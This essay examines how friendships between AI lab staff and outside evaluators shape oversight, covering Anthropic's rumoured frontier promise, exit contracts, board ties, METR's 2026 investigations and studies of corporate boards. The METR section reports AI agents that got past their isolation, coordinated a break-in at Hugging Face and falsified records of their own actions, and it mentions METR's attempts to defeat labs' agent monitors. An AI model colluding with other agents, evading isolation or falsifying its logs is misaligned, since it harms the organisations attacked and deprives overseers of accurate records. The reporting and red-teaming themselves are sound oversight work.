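The two sides disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic mostly used the original version of GPT-4 in its benchmark comparisons. A newer version scored higher than Claude 3 on every test both had taken, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported better results for it. A few weeks later, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In Slashdot's *Claude 3 Surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the First Time*, the independent researcher Simon Willison noted that the best available models now came from a company other than OpenAI. Someone could still argue that Anthropic had kept its assurance if it covered only "meaningful" advances.

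An Anthropic employee who had been in the community since before the company existed gave the most detailed defence, in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them make such a promise. He had heard the rumour only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. Staff did say they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, but he had always taken this as a general thought about strategy. He attributed the rumour to an honest miscommunication that was distorted as people repeated it.

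Moskovitz and Gwern heard Amodei themselves, so retelling can't explain what they believed. At most, they mistook a current policy for a lasting one. But retelling can turn a plan into a promise. If Anthropic staff said that they didn't mean to push the frontier for now, and each person who repeated this had a one-in-five chance of dropping "for now", the qualifier would survive four retellings only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

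Other testimony pointed the other way. One participant knew a different Anthropic employee who said the understanding had been widespread in 2022. That employee didn't want to be quoted verbatim in public, so the participant sent the quotation to the defender in a private message. The defender replied publicly that the information was not new to him and that the participant's summary of it was inaccurate. Other readers couldn't see the message, so they couldn't assess which description was right.

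Two of the company's arguments are stronger. Anthropic's policy is to judge a model by the harm it could do, whatever other companies have released, because a lab that treats a competitor's dangerous model as permission to release its own joins a race to the bottom. That is a coherent reason to drop a rule about staying behind. Anthropic also gave a direct answer about its policy. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a reader reported asking whether the company had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the reader, Anthropic said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

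Anthropic most likely did intend to hold back in 2022 and later changed its mind. One participant in the Claude 3 discussion dated the change to between late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT greatly increased competition. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT appeared. If this is right, the information was true and early, but nobody told the people who had relied on it when it stopped being true. The same evidence would also fit a worse possibility, that Amodei chose words that would reassure safety-minded people without committing himself. Some critics thought his pitch to investors flatly contradicted what he had told Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, because a company could hold back its best models and still be too far ahead for newcomers to catch.

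### Why nobody could hold Anthropic to it

The listener cannot enforce an assurance of this kind. Moskovitz and Gwern had no contract, no agreed wording and no date for reviewing the policy. Gwern could do little to penalize Anthropic beyond withholding technical ideas. When other commenters asked whether he would keep sharing them, he said he would probably pause for a while, though he thought the company had little need of them.

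Anthropic, however, could benefit from the belief without having promised anything. One critic in the Claude 3 discussion suspected that safety-conscious engineers were more willing to join a lab they thought wasn't racing, and found it implausible that the company hadn't noticed what people believed. A defender elsewhere on the forum replied that the community had treated a few conversations and one line in an essay as a solemn vow, and that most people who describe their plans are only describing how they feel at the moment. The critics answered that it was odd for so many people to make the same mistake over several years, always in Anthropic's favour. They had a point, though wishful thinking would also produce mistakes in one direction.

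Outsiders could also have asked whether the assurance was plausible. A late commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that hardly any commercial research organisation could keep such a promise when it was able to break it, and advised those who had believed it to re-examine anything else they had accepted because they wanted it to be true. Another commenter replied that the promise had seemed less far-fetched when Anthropic was founded, before billions of dollars were at stake. Even so, a stranger with no affection for the company would probably have been more sceptical.

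The belief reached a wider public in a firmer form. Soon after the launch, *Claude Doesn't Want to Die*, an article for general readers, mentioned concern that Anthropic was violating its "informal commitments". By mid-2024 the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* more cautiously called the stance the company's "vibe" around 2022, and said it was unfortunate that Anthropic had still not clarified it. One forum member proposed a better arrangement, in which a lab would publish a policy, follow it until it decided otherwise, and promise to announce any change. If Anthropic had done this in 2022, outsiders would not have needed to rely on Moskovitz's impression.

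### What staff can tell their friends

Employees who are careful about confidentiality tell outsiders little that isn't already public, even when they talk a lot. In the comments on *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests that an outside critic published in 2024, the Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he needs an independent public source for every claim he makes about his work, and that he routinely shows drafts to several colleagues before posting. He also teaches introductory courses on AI safety to Anthropic staff, in which he separates public from confidential material so that they can talk freely to friends and family about the public part.

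An outsider whose friends follow this rule will learn little from them that she couldn't have read, though they may tell her which documents are worth reading. A friend can also get a request to the right people. The critic had chosen Anthropic as the lab most likely to listen and sent the list to Hatfield-Dodds two weeks before publishing it. Hatfield-Dodds passed it to colleagues but declined to answer point by point. He thought that the company had already considered many of the requests, and that auditors and standards for some of them didn't yet exist. One request was for Anthropic to confirm that its scaling policy had replaced its earlier policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch.

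Another commenter said that when they criticised Anthropic, for example over its lobbying on a Californian AI bill, people often replied that it wouldn't seem so bad to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, but couldn't say what that was. Several people found this pattern troubling. The reassurance may have been true, but confidentiality makes reassurance easier to share than bad news. An employee can tell a friend that things are better than they look without revealing a secret or annoying a manager. Saying that things are worse than they look could get him into trouble even before he explains why.

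### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

Outsiders often rely on people who have left a lab, who should be freer to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. A friend who had signed therefore could not criticise OpenAI or explain why she was holding back.

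At least one departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI without accepting the extra confidentiality obligations. He had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work), but he gradually lost trust in its leaders and resigned. He spoke to reporters under his own name. Another former employee announced that he was under no obligation to avoid criticism, and EA Forum members collected such statements alongside the news reports.

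Former staff, the forums and the press each did something the others couldn't. Former staff knew the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, and those who hadn't signed could speak about them. Forum posts about refusing to sign made other people's silence more noticeable. Kelsey Piper's reporting forced OpenAI to respond publicly, and the company said it would not take anyone's equity for refusing to sign. It is unclear how much friendship helped her. She wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, so former staff from that community may have found her easier to trust. But her sources would have needed a news outlet however many safety researchers they knew.

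OpenAI then withdrew the terms, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. One LessWrong commenter guessed that this exception mainly covered people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, some of OpenAI's best-informed critics were still not free to speak, and neither their friends nor the public could tell how much they were leaving out. Another commenter was surprised that few former OpenAI employees in policy or evaluation jobs said whether they were bound, since an obligation not to criticise a lab would seem to disqualify someone from judging it. Such an obligation can create a conflict of interest even for someone with no friends left at the company.

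### Anthropic's own agreements

That summer Habryka raised the same issue about Anthropic on LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, replied that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said it had never tied them to vested equity. It had come to see that the terms conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear on that point.

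Habryka disputed the last point in a comment under McCandlish's statement, writing that the agreements he had seen unambiguously forbade employees to mention the clause. He didn't say how he had come to see them, but presumably someone had shown him a document that its signatories had promised to keep secret. In this case a personal contact probably did pass on information that Anthropic would not have volunteered, in a form that was hard to explain away.

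He also pressed for an answer on whether the company had asked employees to sign secret agreements. In a further reply in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, the co-founder said Anthropic was not claiming that it hadn't. The co-founder added that everybody was now free to disclose having signed one, whatever their contract had required, though the company would still honour mutual agreements.

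The strongest confirmation came from Neel Nanda, who had spent six months at Anthropic and left in mid-2022. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed agreement of this kind in exchange for a cash payment. He had no equity for the company to threaten, and he described nothing shady about the payment. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. After the thread began, he asked Anthropic to release him from the clause and the duty to keep it secret, and it did.

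Nanda's account supports McCandlish on the absence of threats and Habryka on the secrecy. It also shows how slowly social ties can bring out information that a contract keeps secret. Nanda was well known in the safety community and must have had many friends who would have liked to know, yet he disclosed his agreement only about two years after signing it. Anthropic started changing its standard terms within weeks of the Vox report about OpenAI and before the LessWrong thread, so the OpenAI scandal probably prompted that change. The thread seems to have led Anthropic to give public permission to disclose and to release Nanda.

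A current Anthropic employee said in the discussion that he had read his own contract carefully, both before signing and a few days earlier, and had found nothing of the sort. Somebody pointed out that OpenAI's current staff wouldn't have seen its agreement either, because people were shown it only when they left. An outsider who had asked this employee over dinner would have received an honest answer that didn't settle whether Anthropic had a similar agreement, because a friend at a lab can vouch only for what someone in his position gets to see.

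Another participant said that such clauses were very common, and that a law firm's templates for a small startup had included them. This makes bad intent less likely, but it doesn't much help outsiders trying to learn about a company from people who have left it, since they would lose the same information whether the clause came from a standard template or a deliberate plan.

### What a board seat taught Open Philanthropy

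Holden Karnofsky had unusually close personal access to a lab for an outsider. He joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership in response. Karnofsky expected to use his position to argue for more alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI already wanted to do high-quality basic research, so its success there would be weak evidence of his influence.

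Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI is the most expensive known attempt to learn about a lab through close relationships. Open Philanthropy set out in advance to judge it by whether anything concrete had changed at OpenAI or in its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and how far the two agreed on the main risks. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, before any decision about renewal. It does not seem to have published the results of any of these reviews.

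Karnofsky almost certainly learned a lot from his board seat and his housemates, but directors have to keep company information confidential. What he learned may have improved Open Philanthropy's later grants, but it gave researchers and journalists outside the board nothing they could check.

Critics on LessWrong doubted that the influence had run in the intended direction. One pointed out that after Karnofsky joined the board, OpenAI made both his fiancée, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario vice-presidents, and compared this with companies that win over regulators by hiring their relatives. Another thought each side might have been trying to capture the other, since paying for a board seat and for safety-minded employees to be promoted was a reasonable way to change OpenAI. The suspicion about the promotions is weak, because Dario Amodei was a leading researcher who might well have become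 a vice-president anyway. If OpenAI was trying to win the family's goodwill, it failed, since the siblings left and founded its main competitor.

According to a third participant, Karnofsky had apparently said in an informal discussion that he gave up his OpenAI board seat because his wife's move to Anthropic created a conflict of interest. This account is second-hand, but another commenter had understood the same, and the timing fits. If it is true, Open Philanthropy lost its direct representation at OpenAI because of the relationships it had expected to help the two organisations communicate.

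Open Philanthropy may have kept an indirect tie to OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, and the same participant guessed that she had taken Karnofsky's place. When Sam Altman later tried to remove her, his pretext, according to Gwern, was a passing reference in a paper she had co-written to Anthropic's not pushing the frontier as OpenAI did. Anthropic's reputation for restraint thus became part of a fight over control of OpenAI, though outsiders were still arguing in 2024 about what that reputation was based on. Whatever the directors had learned about Altman, they lacked the support among staff and investors to keep him out after they dismissed him.

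Nobody has shown which of OpenAI's projects or policies after the grant depended on Karnofsky's presence, though defenders of the grant could say that OpenAI did more alignment work because of him. OpenAI did do such work, and its early safety researchers included his housemates, but they were already there before the grant. Board minutes, research budgets from before and after 2017, or accounts by executives who changed their minds after arguing with him could provide evidence, but none of these is public. Many senior safety staff left in 2021 because they distrusted the leadership, which suggests that any influence he had was limited in the area where Open Philanthropy most wanted it.

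### Confidences that never became public

All three episodes became known because something went wrong or somebody objected, so they are a poor guide to what friends ordinarily tell each other. Engineers may often mention a weak test to an evaluator they are friends with, who then asks a sharper question without revealing why. If the lab fixes the problem, nobody outside will trace the fix to the friendship.

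Suppose lab employees give their friends 100 true warnings and 40 false reassurances. If 5% of the warnings and 30% of the reassurances become public, the record will contain five true warnings and 12 false reassurances. A reader would conclude that lab employees mostly mislead their friends, even though the true warnings were two and a half times as common. Different rates could produce the opposite error. Journalists have a reason to confirm a true story about secret contracts, for example, while a false rumour that a friend passes on may never be written down.

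Like the disclosures of ties, these episodes mostly concern Anthropic. Its staff argue with outsiders on LessWrong under their own names, so disputes there about an assurance leave comments on record. No comparable episode has made public what Google DeepMind's staff said in confidence, perhaps because they reveal less, have made fewer questionable promises or have friends who kept quiet.

An evaluator such as METR could supply some of the missing information by keeping a private log of leads that reached its staff through friends. The log would note each lead's date, whether it proved correct and whether a document later confirmed it. After a few years the evaluator could publish the totals without identifying anyone. The log would include reassurances that turned out to be wrong, which people tend to forget, and would show how often a friend's tip arrived before the lab's own announcement.

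## How outsiders with ties judged the labs in 2026

METR has disclosed ties that might compromise it, writing that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked alongside some lab staff in Constellation, a shared Berkeley office (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In 2026 METR investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, and placed six of its employees inside Anthropic. Its published work gives some idea of how outsiders with such ties judge a lab, although readers can't tell which METR employees have them.

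### METR's people and its rules

METR recruits from the same pool as the labs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs people who know the latest research and might otherwise work at a lab. These people often already have friends at labs.

In a forum exchange about METR's hiring, a METR employee thought only two or three staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant looked through the staff list and recognised about half the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, since people can spend years going to the field's events and looking for projects before getting a full-time job in it. The second count is more useful for judging friendships.

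METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations that lab employees make or direct, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its named donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant assessment. The promise to disclose is the one that matters for social ties, because METR can't ask employees to give up their friends.

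METR can publish more freely than it could under its early confidentiality agreements. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude in that period did not amount to an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR still keeps a good deal private. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its relationships with labs as well as to the labs' own information.

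### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators in before it had finished its own inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Cotra's husband is Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher and Anthropic trustee.

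Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, who didn't play down any of their findings, also reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had done so on a small scale.

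The investigators' findings, however, were about the agents. OpenAI had chosen the dates the investigators could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) listed what they could not look into, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' misconduct in detail without having to judge the managers responsible for the test.

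OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

They wrote in a footnote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware the report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their answers to the seven questions.

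Few evaluators would admit so plainly in print that they had softened a report. The footnote doesn't identify the affected passages, so readers can't tell whether the investigators toned down an adjective or dropped a paragraph. The investigators said they wanted to keep this kind of access open, and someone who had never met anyone from OpenAI would have had the same motive. Friendship could have added to the effect, but the footnote gives no sign that it did.

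Money is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models worth about $400,000, roughly 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that METR had raised over the previous six months. METR could have paid for that itself, but it could get the agents' transcripts only from OpenAI.

The three investigators also had little time. They each spent at most six days on the premises, and the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, and described them as often unreliable.

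Members of the investigators' own community criticized the terms more harshly than the investigators had. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow, and complained that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity. The reader said it reminded them of the earlier investigation into Sam Altman's conduct, which they considered more or less a cover-up. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice to fill gaps in their data.

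Another commenter refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter said the authors had done a great job and criticized only OpenAI. But the authors had agreed to those terms, and a stranger might have blamed them a little too. The commenter may have been sparing people the forum respects, or may have thought, reasonably, that a restricted report was better than none.

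### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). That month it also corrected its July explanation of the incidents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company conceded that it had made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said it believed. The new account drew on repeated sampling from the transcripts and analysis of the model's internal activity, and it described one of the model's faults as recklessness. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself, but the episode also illustrates why outsiders shouldn't rely on a lab's first account.

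In October Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

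Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

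Other evaluators got worse terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs approval before it publishes. METR's better terms might reflect its closer ties to Anthropic, or its longer record of reviewing the company's reports. Anthropic had not offered such terms readily to anyone. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

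The arrangement will probably create new ties, since six people who share an office with Anthropic's staff will eat lunch with them and, in time, make friends among them, whatever ties they had before. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, who face the same temptation to befriend the people they oversee.

Gyges rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, isn't meaningfully independent of it, and has only authority that the company can take away. Gyges added that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standard for accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would ordinarily have a conflict of interest.

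The complaint about authority would be just as strong if METR's staff had no friends at Anthropic, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Replacing the evaluators with strangers would fix only the problem with accountants' standards. There may also be few suitable strangers. One EA Forum member who didn't regard METR as independent could think of no organisation better placed to do the work.

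### Whether METR was easier on Anthropic

METR's known ties are closer to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began, had lived with Amodei and served as an Anthropic trustee. If friendship softened METR's judgement, one would expect METR to have been easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

The two most comparable projects show no such difference. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In its list of publications, METR reports "several novel vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI. These are one-line summaries by the same organisation, so the similar wording may be partly house style, but METR was evidently willing to report problems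 at Anthropic.

By 5 November, METR had released six assessments of Anthropic or its models that year, compared with three for OpenAI, including the Hugging Face report, and none for Google DeepMind. The difference does not necessarily show favoritism toward a friendly lab, because an evaluator can only assess what a company lets it see. Four of the six were reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written and submitted for comment. Such reviews can strongly criticize a company's argument, but the company chooses what is reviewed.

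METR's reviews included some criticism. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models represented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. The second version took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its report, apparently after reading the first version.

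For both reviews, METR included an appendix on the differences between its own versions, so readers can see how its judgement changed while it was in contact with the company. Readers can't do this for the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators privately gave OpenAI at least two earlier reports, one of which contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of those extracts into the published version.

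So the public record of METR's dealings with OpenAI is thinner, largely because of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was quicker to bring in investigators, who were on its premises about two weeks after the attack ended. As of 5 November, when the eight weeks were about over, METR's list had no report on Anthropic's four incidents. When METR publishes one, outsiders will be able to compare how it treated the same kind of failure at both companies. They should check whether METR examines decisions by Anthropic's managers, which it had no permission to do at OpenAI.

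### The charge of a single network

In September the conservative writer Zach Laidlaw of The Blaze repeated several facts that the New York Post had collected about METR. It had grown out of an organisation led by Amodei's former housemate, Barnes had been close to effective altruism at university, and METR's chief scientist and several other staff had come from Oxford, which Laidlaw called an alleged hub of effective altruist ideas. He concluded that METR was less independent than advertised and that its "globalist roots" put it at odds with his readers' interests.

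The first of these facts is accurate. METR's announcements describe its separation from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, and Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house in 2017. This is a fair reason to suspect that people at METR and Anthropic know each other. Coming from Oxford is hardly evidence of anything, since so many people study and work there, and Laidlaw gave no example of a METR finding distorted by globalism.

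The Stanford Review described the Hugging Face investigators as embedded in the EA network. It noted that Wijk had worked at two EA research groups, that Greenblatt had worked with 80,000 Hours, and that Cotra had worked at Coefficient Giving and was married to Christiano. It also saw evidence of a premeditated effort in a sequence of events that began in late July, when about 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter calling for government action to slow automated AI development. The investigators published in August. Two weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

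The dates and jobs are mostly public record. The premeditation is an inference, and the sequence would look much the same without it, because people who share a worry tend to respond to the same event at about the same time. The sequence also began with an attack by OpenAI's agents, which nobody in the supposed network could have scheduled. A network that wanted the investigators to cause alarm would be unlikely to have let OpenAI limit the scope of their report and redact it.

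The Stanford Review's best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his announcement on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself resigned from OpenAI. Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement with a newspaper, and some campaigners probably knew it was coming. That is a kind of coordination, but an ordinary one for someone who wants people to notice his resignation. The evidence doesn't connect METR or Amodei to the plan.

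The two articles also make conflicting accusations. The Blaze implied that METR's ties made it too lenient, which should have led it to reassure the public about AI, while The Stanford Review claimed that the network was manufacturing a crisis, which should have alarmed the public. Both could be true if the network wants people to fear AI in general but trust Anthropic. In that case, METR would be harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic, but its reports on the two companies' monitoring systems don't fit that pattern.

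In a third version of the charge, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund foundations that support METR, so METR's favourable reviews raise the value of its own funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds the shares but said he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

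The evidence for the last step is weak. METR's list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives, and Oliver Habryka had said that METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money. But the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out an indirect contribution. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees wouldn't necessarily cover one, because an investor isn't an employee.

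None of these articles quotes a reply from METR. The closest thing to one is METR's own disclosure of strong social ties, which reveals more about present friendships than its critics had established. The critics relied on Amodei and Christiano having shared a house about nine years earlier. People in the field told Transformer's reporter that they generally dealt with the tensions from such ties in good faith, but they were describing themselves and their colleagues.

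### The break with Anthropic

By November, some of the people The Stanford Review had placed in the network were denouncing Anthropic, the company at its centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Coxon spoke to the crowd.

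An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had tried to create a "race to the top," in which developers compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. The reply was unlikely to satisfy critics of recursive self-improvement, who object to the race itself.

Coxon worked at Anthropic, and The Standard presents him as someone who combined effective altruism and rationalism. He presumably still has friends among his former colleagues, though he hasn't said so in any of these accounts. When he resigned, he accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

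It is harder to tell how close Adler was to Anthropic. He had worked for OpenAI, whose leaders Anthropic's founders had distrusted enough to leave, and nobody has reported a close friendship between him and anyone at Anthropic. His recorded links to the company are political and professional. According to The Stanford Review, he gave money in April 2026 to a political action committee that got most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Guidelight also helped to organise the July letter that lab employees signed. Adler therefore shared a cause with many of Anthropic's staff, and probably had a fair number of acquaintances there, but he still criticised the company severely.

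These examples refute the strongest version of the charge, that everyone in the community is loyal to Anthropic. But they are weak evidence of how much criticism the ties prevented. Suppose 50 outside researchers with friends at the company have come to think it reckless. If ten say so publicly, reporters will have plenty of harsh quotations even though the other 40 kept quiet.

Adler's second remark is some evidence that something like this happens. He was describing the opinions of "many researchers" he knows, who had presumably shared them with him. Some may have published the same opinions under their own names, but if most had, a reporter would have had less need for Adler to speak for them. Nolan also relied on five unnamed people, three of them former employees and the others familiar with the company, for the claim that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as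 it grew. Former employees may want anonymity because of contracts, shares or future jobs as well as friendships.

The timing is also suggestive. Nolan published Adler's remarks nine days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it had just become one of the most valuable companies in the world and its leaders' calls for a slowdown had made it the public face of AI safety. Members of the community may have decided only then that the company was dangerous, because it was changing fast. Or they may have thought so for years and spoken up once it no longer seemed part of the community. Their statements from 2023 or 2024 would help distinguish these explanations.

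Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on an X account that he had opened within the previous week and had never posted on before. Whatever he had told colleagues and friends about the company while he worked there, his public criticism on X began when he left.

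## Studies of friendship and oversight in boards, audits and peer review

Coxon's silence before he resigned could have come from friendship, loyalty, his contract or a late change of mind, and one case isn't enough to tell which. In other professions, company directors, auditors, stock analysts and scientific referees make thousands of judgements about people they may know. Researchers can compare many of those judgements with a later result, such as a share price or corrected accounts, but they have no such record for people who judge frontier labs.

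Researchers seldom know who is friends with whom. They usually infer friendship from a shared university, club or employer, so their results depend heavily on how accurate that inference is.

### Directors who look independent

US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The usual definition of independence excludes people who work for the company, do business with it or have relatives among its executives, but it ignores friendship. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) counted the independent directors at America's largest companies again, this time taking social ties into account.

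The study used 704 annual records of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005, covering 1,568 directors and chief executives. A director counted as socially tied to the chief executive if they had at least two things in common out of military service, region or country of birth, academic subject, industry, and attendance at the same university at a similar age. One thing in common was enough if both also had ties to the same third director.

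By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when independence also required having no social ties to the chief executive. *Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (Kim, 2009), a dissertation that includes the same research, gives the drug distributor Cardinal Health as an example. In 2000, ten of its 13 directors were officially independent, but only five of them also had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

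Hwang and Kim found that companies whose boards passed both the official and the social tests of independence paid their chief executives about $3.3 million a year less than other companies, after controlling for company size, past performance and many other factors. That was about a quarter of the average pay of $12.8 million. Official independence alone did not reliably predict total pay. Among companies with officially independent boards, those whose boards failed the social test paid $4.1 million more, and their chief executives' jobs depended less on company performance.

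The extra pay was followed by worse results, which wouldn't be expected if there were no favouritism and complicated companies simply needed both an expensive chief executive and a friendly board.

The study's weak point is its measure of social ties. Two people born in the Midwest who both studied economics count as socially tied even if they have never talked outside the boardroom. Of the directors Kim classed as tied, 68% shared a region of birth with the chief executive, 65% an industry and 60% a subject, while just under half had attended the same university. So the study at least partly measures similarity. It also can't rule out that powerful chief executives get both congenial directors and high pay. Kim followed 81 new appointments and found that the average share of socially tied directors dropped from 27.2% to 25.0% when a new chief executive arrived, then rose to 28.4% by the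 third year. She took this as a sign that chief executives choose such directors.

The same test would be almost useless in AI safety. Two people who studied computer science and then worked in the AI industry would meet it, so it would class much of the field as tied to one another, including people who dislike each other. A repeat of the study with evaluators would need to ask about actual friendships.

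### When the rules excluded other ties

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules made it harder for people with employment, family or business links to a company to sit on its audit committee, which supervises its accounts. In another essay in the dissertation, also written with Hwang, Kim found that some companies replaced the directors they had lost with people who had social ties to the chief executive. Those companies then massaged their reported profits more than companies that chose other replacements.

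Kim saw this as a way for chief executives to keep their influence that no rule covered. The companies may also have been short of suitable people, since any chief executive asked to suggest an experienced outsider will think of people he knows. A lab that looks for reviewers with no financial interest in it, as Anthropic's policy requires, could innocently end up with friends of its staff because they make up so many of the qualified people.

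Kim also studied how chief executives use their power over who monitors them, drawing on 812 annual records from Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2006. Where the chief executive helped assign directors to committees, directors with employment, family or business ties made up 21% of the audit committee, compared with 8% otherwise. On pay committees the figures were 12% and 5%. The study bears on labs that select their own evaluators, though it isn't evidence about friendship.

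These directors do not seem to have been given committee places because the chief executive knew best what they were good at. The companies had lower values and poorer subsequent results when such directors did more committee work. When new rules in 2003 kept chief executives out of the assignments, the same directors also lost places on committees whose membership the rules did not cover. The companies would have had no reason to move them if they had been there for their expertise.

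### Takeovers, where a friendly board can help

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells friendly directors more. The model implies that friendship should help a company when it needs advice and harm it when it needs supervision. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, found this pattern in company takeovers. Schmidt's 2009 dissertation, which has almost the same title, describes the research in detail.

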